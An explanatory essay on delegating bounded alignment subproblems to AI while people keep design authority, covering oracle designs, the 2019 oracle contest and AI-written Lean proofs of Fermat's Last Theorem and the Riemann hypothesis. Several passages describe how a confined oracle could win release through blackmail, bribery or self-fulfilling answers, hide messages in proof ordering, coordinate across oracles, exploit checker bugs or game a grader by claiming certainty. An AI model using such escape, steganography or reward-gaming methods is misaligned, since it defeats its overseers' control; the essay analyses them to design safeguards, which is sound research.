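# Delegating bounded alignment subproblems to AI while humans keep the overall design

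## What it means to delegate part of an alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend, without doing harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading plan for solving it, in which AI agents take on a growing share of alignment research until they outperform people at all of it, and people then hand over the main responsibility. In a more cautious arrangement, researchers keep the overall design, give an AI only bounded subproblems, and decide what to do with the answers. A subproblem is bounded if the researchers have settled, before they ask, what form the answer should take and what test it must pass. The AI might prove a lemma (a small theorem on the way to a larger result), measure one effect, or design one component.

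Much of the difficulty of alignment lies in what people take for granted when they give instructions. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of an AI asked to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI should do that and stop, without painting everything that might conceivably be a car, using cheaper white paint under pink light, or building self-replicating machines that keep going after every car is painted. The task can be stated in one line, but there is no design and training programme that people could trust to produce an AI that does this and nothing else.

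### Oracles, and why not to ask for everything

An oracle is an AI system that can answer questions and has no other way to act on the world. The definition goes back at least to *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a paper on how people might use and control such a system. Confinement does not make an oracle harmless, because its answers still affect whoever reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list ways in which a capable oracle could talk itself free, among them blackmail, bribery, feigned benevolence, and answers whose consequences in the world eventually lead to its release. (They propose two designs against this, one that rewards the oracle only when nobody reads its answer and one that keeps the answers very short.)

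Even if the oracle is honest and manipulates nobody, people still have to decide what to ask it. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* argues for asking a great deal, including how to build more powerful oracles and how to design a safe agent (an agent is an AI that acts in the world on its own). In the extreme case, the oracle would produce a complete agent design. This might save years of work, but people would then have to judge a whole design that they did not plan.

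An AI's honesty does little to make the plans it proposes safe. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* considers an honest, interpretable oracle asked for a plan to cure cancer. Human values take a lot of information to specify, so most plans that would work don't account for them, and the likely answer involves agents that acquire power in ways unfriendly to people. The danger comes from which plan the oracle chooses, even though it has neither lied nor acted. A design for an agent is also a plan, and it contains many such choices.

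People also can't safely test an alignment design by building the system and watching what happens. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Griffin (2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give misleading results. With a superintelligent agent, the direct test would be to deploy it, see whether it causes a catastrophe, and correct the design afterwards.

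People often judge designs they did not draw up. Building inspectors, for example, do so with a long record of collapsed buildings to go by. In most fields, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, later research or the behaviour of the finished system exposes the mistakes that reviewers missed, but alignment has no safe equivalent of this feedback.

### A team with three questions

Suppose a team wants a model that answers research questions and truthfully states how sure it is. The team has specified a training pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns data and a starting model into a finished one. The pipeline still has three gaps, and the team asks an AI to fill them.

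One gap concerns the reward scheme. After each answer, the model states a probability $p$ that the answer is right. A grader then marks the answer, with $c=1$ for right and $c=0$ for wrong, and the model receives the reward

$$R = c-(c-p)^2.$$

The team asks the AI for a proof that the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If $q$ is the chance that the grader marks the answer right, the expected reward is $q^2-(p-q)^2$. For any given answer, the best $p$ to state is therefore $q$, and a model that reports honestly earns more by choosing answers that are more likely to be right. (The squared penalty is a common way to reward accurate predictions, and Armstrong and O'Rourke use rules of the same family for their oracles.) A lemma worth delegating would be much harder, but the team would request it in the same way. The team writes the statement in a proof assistant such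 as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step, and the AI must return a proof that the kernel accepts.

The team also wants to know how the learning-rate schedule affects the model's honesty. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers, and the schedule raises or lowers it during training. Both are hyperparameters, settings that people choose and training does not change. How they affect a model's behaviour is an open alignment question. On its Alignment Project website, AISI says it wants theory good enough to forecast which schedule will push a model towards harmful behaviour, so that developers can step in before the harm and the expense occur. The team makes a narrower request. It specifies five schedules, three training runs for each, and one measure, the gap between the probabilities the model states and how often it is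 right on a fixed set of questions, and it asks for five numbers with error ranges.

Last, the team needs a monitor that reads each answer and scores how likely it is to mislead, from 0 to 1. The AI can use any design that takes an answer and returns such a score. The team will accept the monitor if it catches 95% of misleading answers and flags at most 1% of honest ones in a held-out test, which the AI does not see during its search.

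These are all bounded subproblems, but the AI's role in them differs considerably. People draw on the proof and the five numbers when they make a choice, while the monitor becomes a working part of the system.

### Design authority

The nuclear industry calls the role that the team is trying to keep the "design authority". *Design Authority Capability* (2025), a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, defines this as the function within an operating company that is responsible for the integrity of a plant's design over its whole life and has the knowledge to meet that responsibility. A design authority seldom has specialised knowledge of every system in a plant, so it may assign some parts to outside "responsible designers", such as the firms that originally designed them. It cannot delegate responsibility for the design as a whole. ONR expects it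 to understand the outside designers' results, work out what they imply for the rest of the plant, and approve or reject proposed changes. The outside designers should not be able to bypass it by dealing directly with the people who run the plant.

Carried over to alignment, design authority is the power to do five things:

1. Set the goal. The team decided that it wanted truthful confidence, as opposed to, say, the most persuasive answers.
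2. Divide the problem. It decided that the reward, the schedule and the monitor were separate questions, and that these were the ones to ask.
3. Write the acceptance test. It wrote the formal statement of the lemma, chose the measure of honesty and set the 95-in-100 threshold.
4. Judge the answer with understanding. Someone on the team can explain why an answer is right and what it assumes.
5. Decide whether to adopt it. A monitor can pass its test and still be a poor thing to install, perhaps because nobody can follow how it works.

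Understanding is probably the easiest of these to lose without noticing. The lemma's proof, for example, treats $q$ as fixed once the model has chosen an answer. But suppose the grader is a person who sees the stated probability and will mark any answer right if the model claims complete certainty. Then $q$ depends on $p$, and a model that always states $p=1$ gets the maximum reward of 1 every time, whether or not its answers are true. The proof is still valid and the kernel still accepts it, so to notice the problem, someone has to know both what the lemma assumes and how the grading works. ONR's list of what a design authority must know includes this kind of knowledge: why the design is as it is, the assumptions behind each step, and how to reproduce the design calculations if needed.

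*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation involves assigning authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing up a task. How much a team delegates also depends on the size of the request, because a broad request may require the delegate to divide the task further. A team that asks for 15 specified training runs has already decided how to divide the problem. If it instead asks the AI to "make the model more honest", it leaves most of that division to the AI, and quite possibly the choice of acceptance test too.

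Tomašev and colleagues also sort tasks by how easily people can verify the result and how easily they can undo it. Mathematical proofs allow what they call "trustless" delegation, because people can check the proof instead of trusting whoever wrote it. Open-ended research needs either a delegate people have good reason to trust or expensive supervision. The team can easily discard any of its three answers before using them. Once it has trained its model on the reward scheme and begun to rely on the monitor, a mistake is harder to reverse.

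### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

An acceptance test is reliable only to the extent that people agree on what counts as success. Bowkis and colleagues, following the Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, have clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

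People can supervise a task even when its criteria are fuzzy. Few could define exactly what makes something a photograph of a bus, but nearly everyone can recognize one. The hard cases are those in which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of evidence, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

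Alignment has more fuzzy tasks than most fields because researchers cannot directly measure whether a deployed model will do harm. They measure proxies, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then someone has to judge what the results imply. The biggest such judgement is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely a new AI system is to be safe, based on many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep making this assessment and setting targets in the early stages of automation, while AI agents run the experiments.

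Tasks that look crisp can also contain fuzzy decisions. In automated red teaming, where an AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, the AI has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results. In the learning-rate measurement, if one of the 15 training runs goes wrong halfway through, the AI may drop it, restart it or count it as a bad result. That choice could change which schedule comes out best, and nobody could tell from the five numbers what the AI had done.

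Researchers can make a fuzzy problem crisper by choosing a metric for it. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes one for finished models, in which an auditing agent tries to elicit misbehaviour from the model and a separate AI judges the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best alignment metric so far. An AI can then work to raise a score like this, which is the set-up in Anthropic's studies of automated alignment researchers. A person with design authority still has to judge whether the score keeps tracking alignment under heavy optimisation, which is itself a fuzzy question.

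### Three types of alignment work

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, divides the field by what an AI would be doing. Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments for a given notion of what people are aiming for. Conceptual alignment research means improving that notion, by theory or by judgement, and includes working out how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making particular AI systems more aligned, for example by auditing their training data or monitoring them during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering.

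The essay counts benchmark design as conceptual work, although the people who run alignment experiments now usually design the measurements too, and Cotton-Barratt grants that this is often the hardest part of the job. AI developers are on course to automate the running of experiments anyway, since research on making AI more capable needs much the same skills. This could plausibly happen before the choice of what to measure is automated, because conceptual work has no verifiable signal of progress and is therefore harder to automate. If automated experimenters become plentiful first, good specifications of what they should measure become more valuable.

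In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) similarly distinguishes empirical alignment research, much of which looks like normal science, from some other forms of alignment research that may be unusually hard to evaluate.

Two of the team's three questions are easy to classify, since the learning-rate measurement is empirical and the monitor is direct work. The lemma is theory, which would make it conceptual, yet its proof comes with a clear signal of success. Choosing a formal statement that captures the team's worry, which has to happen before the proof, has no such signal. David Demitri Africa argues that, for formalisation in general, AI can help people brainstorm candidates but cannot yet replace human judgement about whether a candidate captures the right concern. So the team hands over the proof and keeps the choice of statement, even though both are conceptual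 work.

### What the strategy depends on

Delegation is worthwhile only if alignment problems divide well. A decomposition must do more than list open problems. It must divide a problem into parts whose solutions people can combine into a solution of the whole. The team could get a correct lemma, five correct numbers and a correct monitor, and still end up with a model that misleads people on questions too hard for any grader to mark, because none of the three requests covered those questions. Bowkis and colleagues set the fairly modest standard that dividing a task helps as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They consider it an open question how far the hard research tasks in alignment meet this standard.

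A team may also have formal authority over the design without actually controlling it. A year later, the same team might be getting forty lemmas a day from the AI, along with suggestions for which lemmas to request next. It might run the proof checker, skim the summaries and adopt nearly everything, because nearly everything has worked so far. A person would still sign off on each of the five parts, but those approvals would mean little if nobody on the team could reject one of the lemmas for a reason of their own.

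## Early proposals: asking a confined AI only for checkable answers

Early proposals for questioning a confined AI tend to make worst-case assumptions about it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI, or oracle, is arbitrarily intelligent and gives whatever answer earns it the most reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would lead to its release, and so to the highest reward. An ordinary oracle would always choose that answer. One of their two designs ensures that the oracle gains nothing from giving it, and the other prevents the oracle from giving it at all.

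### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

If people shut the oracle down before reading its answer, it can't gain from anything a reader does, but it also has no incentive to be useful. The counterfactual oracle adds an incentive by scoring occasional, randomly chosen answers that nobody reads. The system erases each of these answers before anyone sees it, but an automatic scorer keeps a hidden copy, checks it against what later happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

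Suppose the question is about some quantity $F$, such as a share price in three months' time, and the oracle answers $o$. Let $I_E$ be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a rule for scoring predictions, such as the squared penalty $-(F-o)^2$. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E].$$

The lottery fixes $P(E)$, so the oracle can only improve the second factor, which covers only the cases where nobody reads the answer. In those cases $o$ can't influence $F$, so the best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ if the prediction stays secret. The oracle gains no reward from including a bribe or a threat, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

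Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed secret, company number $i$ made a profit of $26-i$. If it became public, investors and customers reacted, and the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from the secret predictions. Its error fell to zero on those but not on the public ones, because it was still predicting the profit each company would have made if the prediction had stayed secret.

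Researchers disagree about whether such an answer is useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends questions of this kind for a "Scientist AI", a system that would predict without pursuing goals. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once people have read the answer, it no longer describes the world they are in. For the company above, the only prediction that would come true after publication is 10.5. But asking for a prediction that will be true once published is also risky, because often several predictions qualify. Heitzig imagines a startup whose chance of success becomes 10% if the oracle announces 10%, and 90% if it announces 90%. An oracle that chose between these predictions would be choosing the startup's chance of success. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities determined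 by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice to make.

The counterfactual design also depends heavily on the scorer. An oracle asked "Will this treatment work?" gives a useful answer only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the scorer receives the result. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) lists further gaps. A hostile government or AI might take control of the reward signal, and an oracle that foresaw this would give answers to suit whoever had taken control. Training might also produce a model that pursues something other than its reward on the current question, so the argument from incentives would no longer apply. People can make the lottery look safer by reading nearly every answer, but the oracle then learns less. If one answer in a thousand is erased, the oracle learns from only one question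 in a thousand, and a participant in the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* warned that learning becomes extremely slow when erasures are rare.

### Counting the bits

With the low-bandwidth oracle, people read every answer, but the oracle has to choose from a list $L$ that they wrote beforehand. Each choice carries at most $\log_2|L|$ bits, which is 1 bit for yes or no, 5 bits for a list of 32 answers, and just under 10 for a list of a thousand companies. A persuasive argument for releasing the oracle doesn't fit into 5 bits. But nobody knows exactly how short a dangerous message could be, so people have to guess at a limit and stay well below it.

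A low-bandwidth oracle can still make its own predictions come true, because people act on what they read. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. With such questions, people can score the answers themselves, even by subjective judgement. For example, to find a promising research project, they could fund both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

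The limit has to hold for the whole conversation. Twenty yes-or-no answers make 20 bits, enough for over a million different messages, and an oracle that optimized its total reward could split a harmful message across answers that are each harmless. Each question therefore has to be a separate episode with its own reward, and the oracle must not optimize for anything that comes later.

Using several oracles doesn't avoid the limit either. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the rest. If they can check only the combined answer, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for this design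 break into small sub-questions whose answers people can verify one at a time. Few research problems can be divided this way.

### The 2019 contest

In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask such oracles. After seeing some early entries, he tightened the rules. Entrants had to state how long an episode would last and how the outcome would be calculated. The oracle could run only once per episode and had to receive its reward by the end, so any long-term benefit had to be estimated by then. For a counterfactual oracle, an automatic system also had to produce the estimate without anyone seeing the answer. Much of what alignment researchers would most like to ask fails this test, such as whether a theory of alignment is right, because there is no date on which a machine could mark the answer.

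Wei Dai won the prize for counterfactual questions. As Armstrong explained in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best entries were questions about what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. In one of Wei Dai's versions, the oracle predicts the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, over some future period. After an erasure, people wait for the period to end, and a machine-learning model measures how closely the predicted posts resemble those that readers rated highest.

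This would deliver research early, in a form people might have written anyway. But the oracle is scored on how closely its output resembles popular work, so it would get full marks for reproducing a mistaken argument that the forum's readers would have admired. People would have to judge the predicted posts as they judge any other research, and they would not have chosen the questions the posts address.

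A participant called cousin_it won 150 dollars for finding a more alarming flaw. If a hostile AI arises during the period that the oracle is predicting, an accurate oracle may deliver text written by that AI to people in the present. If many oracles are in use and their periods overlap, a message could travel back through them from decades ahead. The discussion produced a partial remedy: after an erasure, stop using oracles for as long as the erased prediction extended into the future. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a related problem with asking a predictive model for a solution to alignment dated today. Such a solution is so unlikely to appear now that the model may infer something strange, perhaps that a malign superintelligence has tricked everyone into believing one exists.

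Wei Dai and William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize. Dai proposed a scheme to predict crimes, while William_S's entry leaves far more of the work to people. A team with a plan for an aligned AI lists possible lines of criticism, and the oracle picks one, which gives the team only a few bits of advice about where to look. The team picks another at random and spends a fixed time thinking about both. If the oracle's choice proves more useful, the oracle gets its reward.

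James Giammona's entry is the closest to modern practice. He proposed asking a counterfactual oracle for a proof of an important theorem, perhaps one of the Millennium Prize problems, in a format that a proof assistant can check. The oracle's penalty is 0 if the proof assistant accepts the proof and 1 if it doesn't. The answer can be scored immediately and without human judgment, and publishing it can't change whether the theorem is true.

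Giammona saw two risks: people might be unable to follow the proof, and the oracle might exploit a bug in the checker. He suggested using several checkers to reduce the second risk. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* discusses a case in which a developer used such a bug to build a fake proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and published it as part of a company launch. Anyone who reviewed that proof could spot the trick, but the paper predicts that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

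### Releasing only the verdict

A proof can be unsafe to read even if a flawless checker has verified it. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered asking a hostile superintelligence for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof could be valid and still contain a coded threat or an argument for giving the AI more power. In Christiano's scheme, a filter therefore checks the proof, withholds it from human readers, and reports a single bit indicating whether the AI succeeded.

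The question almost entirely determines that bit. The AI can make a sound checker report "proved" only by finding a proof, which is impossible if the theorem has none. People who see "proved" therefore learn a fact that was settled when they wrote down the statement. The AI can otherwise only fail on purpose or send a signal through the time it takes. Christiano removed the second option by having the filter accept proofs for ten minutes and always report at the end.

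Releasing the proof again gives the AI a lot of freedom in what it outputs. If a theorem has $N$ valid proofs within the length limit, the AI's choice among them can carry $\log_2 N$ bits, and $N$ is usually enormous. For example, if a proof opens with 20 lemmas that don't depend on each other, the AI can order them in $20!$ ways, about $2.4\times10^{18}$, which is enough to encode 61 bits. This is about twelve times the 5-bit limit in the two-oracle example, and the AI can encode more in variable names and unnecessary steps. One participant in the contest discussion remarked that it is easy to hide messages in a correct proof by adding extra lemmas. A proof checker would accept these lemmas because every step is valid.

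To get the proof without giving the AI a choice, Christiano proposed asking for the shortest one, with ties broken by alphabetical order. People first ask, with a fresh AI each time, whether there is a proof of length 1, of length 2, and so on. Once they know the length, they ask whether such a proof begins with 0, then whether it begins with 00, and so on until they have the whole proof. This takes about two questions per bit of the proof. Christiano estimated that a more efficient search could recover a proof a trillion symbols long in about 80 questions.

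The checker can verify any proof the AI supplies, but if the AI supplies none, the checker can't determine whether no such proof exists, the AI couldn't find one, or the AI withheld it. By selectively withholding proofs, a series of AIs could lead people past the shortest proof to a longer one containing a message. Christiano hoped to prevent this by destroying any AI that failed to supply a proof. Readers replied that the AIs might coordinate, or that one might expect to undo its punishment after escaping. Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

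A contest participant suggested making the AI also prove that no shorter proof exists. That is usually much harder to prove than the theorem itself, but interactive proofs offer a way to check it. In an interactive proof, a fast verifier sends random challenges to a powerful, untrusted prover and accepts the claim only if the replies are consistent. Complexity theorists proved long ago that this works for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Determining whether a theorem has no proof below a given length is such a problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to apply the method to AI safety. The older results don't cover computations that consult human judgement or the web, so the paper supplies new protocols for special cases, such as computations whose result stays the same if a few of the consulted answers are wrong. An AI could still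 refuse to take part in any of these protocols.

### Are there enough questions to ask?

A more ordinary weakness of proof-only oracles is that people have to know what they want proved. Logan Zoellner wrote *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* to refute the claim that a mathematical prover would be no help at all with alignment. Its 20 uses include encryption that no future AI could break, an image generator that provably never reproduces its training images, a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", and a proof of the Collatz conjecture. The list also includes the alignment problem itself, counting an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with unlimited time to study the world the AI created, would approve of it.

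Most replies were unfavourable. Zoellner's oracle accepts a problem stated about as precisely as one in a mathematics olympiad and translates it into formal logic, and critics pointed out that this translation is most of the work. One noted that people had spent years trying to formally specify an AI that makes diamonds, a deliberately simple goal. Another doubted that the approval of simulated humans would adequately define alignment, since an AI might create a world that only looks good to its judges. Even the critic who thought the chatbot worth attempting said that someone would first have to define "helpful", "harmless" and "honest", and would probably do so less well than they would like. Zoellner maintained that the proposal still had some uses, but conceded that only two or three were practical with the systems people were likely to have in the near future.

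The concession seems about right, and better theorem provers don't change it much. AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, but people had already stated them. In alignment theory, much of the work is finding a statement worth proving, although researchers have now stated some conjectures precisely enough to give to an AI.

A bare yes is also more useful for some questions than for others. If a team's design relies on a lemma, a yes to the lemma lets the team go ahead, and a yes to its negation saves months of wasted effort. The team still doesn't learn why, so it may not notice when a small change to the design makes the lemma irrelevant. For Zoellner's image generator, a yes would establish only that such a program exists. People could extract the program one bit at a time, as in Christiano's scheme, to remove the AI's influence over which solution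 they get, but that doesn't make the solution safe. Christiano observed that people may be in trouble if a typical solution to the problem they wrote down is destructive.

Others gave up the one-bit limit to get more useful answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists yes-or-no answers as one way to control a superintelligent oracle, but it focuses on "math oracles", more modest systems that serve as components of larger ones. Computer algebra software manipulates formulas quickly but sometimes gets special cases wrong. For instance, the usual formula for the integral of $x^n$ breaks down at $n=-1$, where the correct answer is $\ln x$. Sarma and Hay want to join such software to theorem provers so that a checker can catch these errors, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would read full answers, and the safety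 gain would come from reliable components that a more capable AI couldn't exploit.

In *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, Donald Hobson proposes letting the AI contribute ideas as well. People type in only definitions, built up from the axioms of set theory, and train a model to prove or disprove random statements about them. They then define computer programs as mathematical objects and ask the model for short programs that solve a toy problem and satisfy many short, interesting theorems. Hobson hopes some of these theorems will be insights into how AI works. He insists that people should only read the programs, and should not even install anything that could run them. The scheme's safety depends on the model knowing almost nothing about human psychology or its own hardware, and there is no limit on how much the model can write. The scheme partly solves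 the shortage of questions, but it does so by letting the AI choose which programs and theorems people will think about.

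## Fermat and Riemann: human-stated theorems with machine-written proofs

James Giammona's contest entry proposed asking an oracle for a machine-checkable proof of a famous theorem. By the end of 2026 mathematicians had two such proofs, although neither came from a confined oracle. Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof on paper, which Anthropic's AI model Claude translated into Lean in August. The Riemann hypothesis had no proof until 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one that he and Claude had found. People had stated both theorems long before, and AI wrote nearly all of the Lean code for both proofs.

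### What the kernel checks and what people read

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, describe Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Here is a small theorem in Lean, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
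  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The statement is everything before `:=`. It means that if a natural number $a$ is twice some number $k$ and a natural number $b$ is twice some number $m$, then $a+b$ is twice some number $n$. The last three lines are the proof. They get $k$ and $m$ from the assumptions, use $k+m$ as the required $n$, and call a routine named `omega` to do the arithmetic. Lean expands these lines into explicit logical steps for the kernel to check. If the last line used $k\times m$ instead of $k+m$, Lean would reject the proof.

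Someone who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement, even if the proof runs to ten million lines. But the kernel can't determine whether the statement is the one people meant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and every $n\geq 3$. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it will never accept a proof of it.

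That slip makes the theorem false, so people would eventually wonder why no proof had arrived. A slip that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally includes an assumption that no numbers satisfy, it becomes trivially true, and an AI will quickly return a valid proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

A refutation works the same way, because refuting a statement means proving its negation. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI supplied a Lean proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and lost that support.

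### Fermat in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993. Several mathematicians checked it for two months and found a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair, according to Anthropic's announcement. The published proof is 129 pages long and relies on decades of earlier work. Buzzard had led a community effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant of £1 million, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

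A small team at Anthropic started its own attempt on 7 August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics or Lean. In *FLT* (2026), Buzzard identifies the published source of the plan as Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, which takes an older route than the one his project was following.

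In outline, a solution to Fermat's equation would give an unusual elliptic curve, a type of curve defined by a cubic equation. Wiles's argument shows that this curve must come from a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet implies that there would then have to be a second modular form, of a kind that doesn't exist, so there can be no solution.

These major steps came from the published argument, but Claude had to divide them much further because Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacked most of the theory they use. Dozens of Claude agents split the work into 29,511 theorems, whose proofs contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The resulting code is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

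The agents organized all this with a dependency graph on Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. Each node of the graph is a theorem statement. If an agent sees that statement A would follow from B and C, it posts B and C as new nodes and proves that they imply A. A counts as proved only when other agents have proved B and C, perhaps by adding further nodes below them. The graph can't contain loops, because then A could depend on B while B depended on A. The agents proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August, and within seconds every statement that depended on it was complete, including Ribet's theorem, the last part of Wiles's argument and Fermat's Last Theorem itself.

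Earlier attempts without the platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Prove2Me also stores statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent that needed a theorem could read its statement and ignore its proof, just as a person can with the final theorem. Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files, with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib.

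People gave little direction beyond occasional encouragement and comments on priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents also had to estimate how much work each part would take, and they were often wrong. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, before another noticed that it needed Ribet's theorem, which the project rated at months of work. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but the agents finished it that night.

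The agents also wrote false statements. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several mistakes early. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review before another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

Such mistakes cost time, but they couldn't make the final result wrong. A false lemma has no proof, so whatever depends on it stays unproved. Even if an agent had defined "modular form" incorrectly, a completed proof would still have been valid, because the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't mention modular forms and the kernel checks that the statement follows from the axioms, whatever route the proof takes. People could therefore safely leave much of the decomposition to the AI. Few other fields have an automatic check that the solutions to the subproblems together solve the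 whole problem.

The platform checked each theorem separately, so the label "Proved" at the top of the graph was not enough to accept the full proof. When a team member asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized, a Claude agent replied that an independent recheck was still to come. The recheck involved recompiling everything from source, matching every proof to its statement, and confirming that the graph had no loops. A separate program later confirmed that the final statement matched the version of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Mathlib.

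Buzzard compiled the code himself, on a machine with 96 processor cores that Anthropic lent him. The Next Web reports that he also checked for cheating by having an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the hundred or so flagged lines and found them harmless. He was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, and he judged that the formalization adds nothing to the mathematics. But he was impressed that AI could now formalize thousands of pages of research in eleven days.

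### Riemann and the four questions

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for suitable complex numbers $s$ is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part $\tfrac12$. The positions of the zeros determine how closely a simple formula matches the number of primes up to a given size.

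This time there was no published proof to follow. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had already worked in a simpler setting. Claude found many of the later steps, often in areas of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of the early reactions.

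Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that AI wrote. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four. Much of the detail comes from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a log of checks that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland began on the day of the release.

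1. *Does the Lean statement match the informal one?* The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* A huge code base could redefine a term so that "Riemann hypothesis" refers to something easier. The community therefore wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this. Sutherland also found that his copy of Mathlib was identical, byte for byte, to the official one.
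4. *Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?* Several checkers by different programmers accepted an exported copy of the proof. The export contains only data, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

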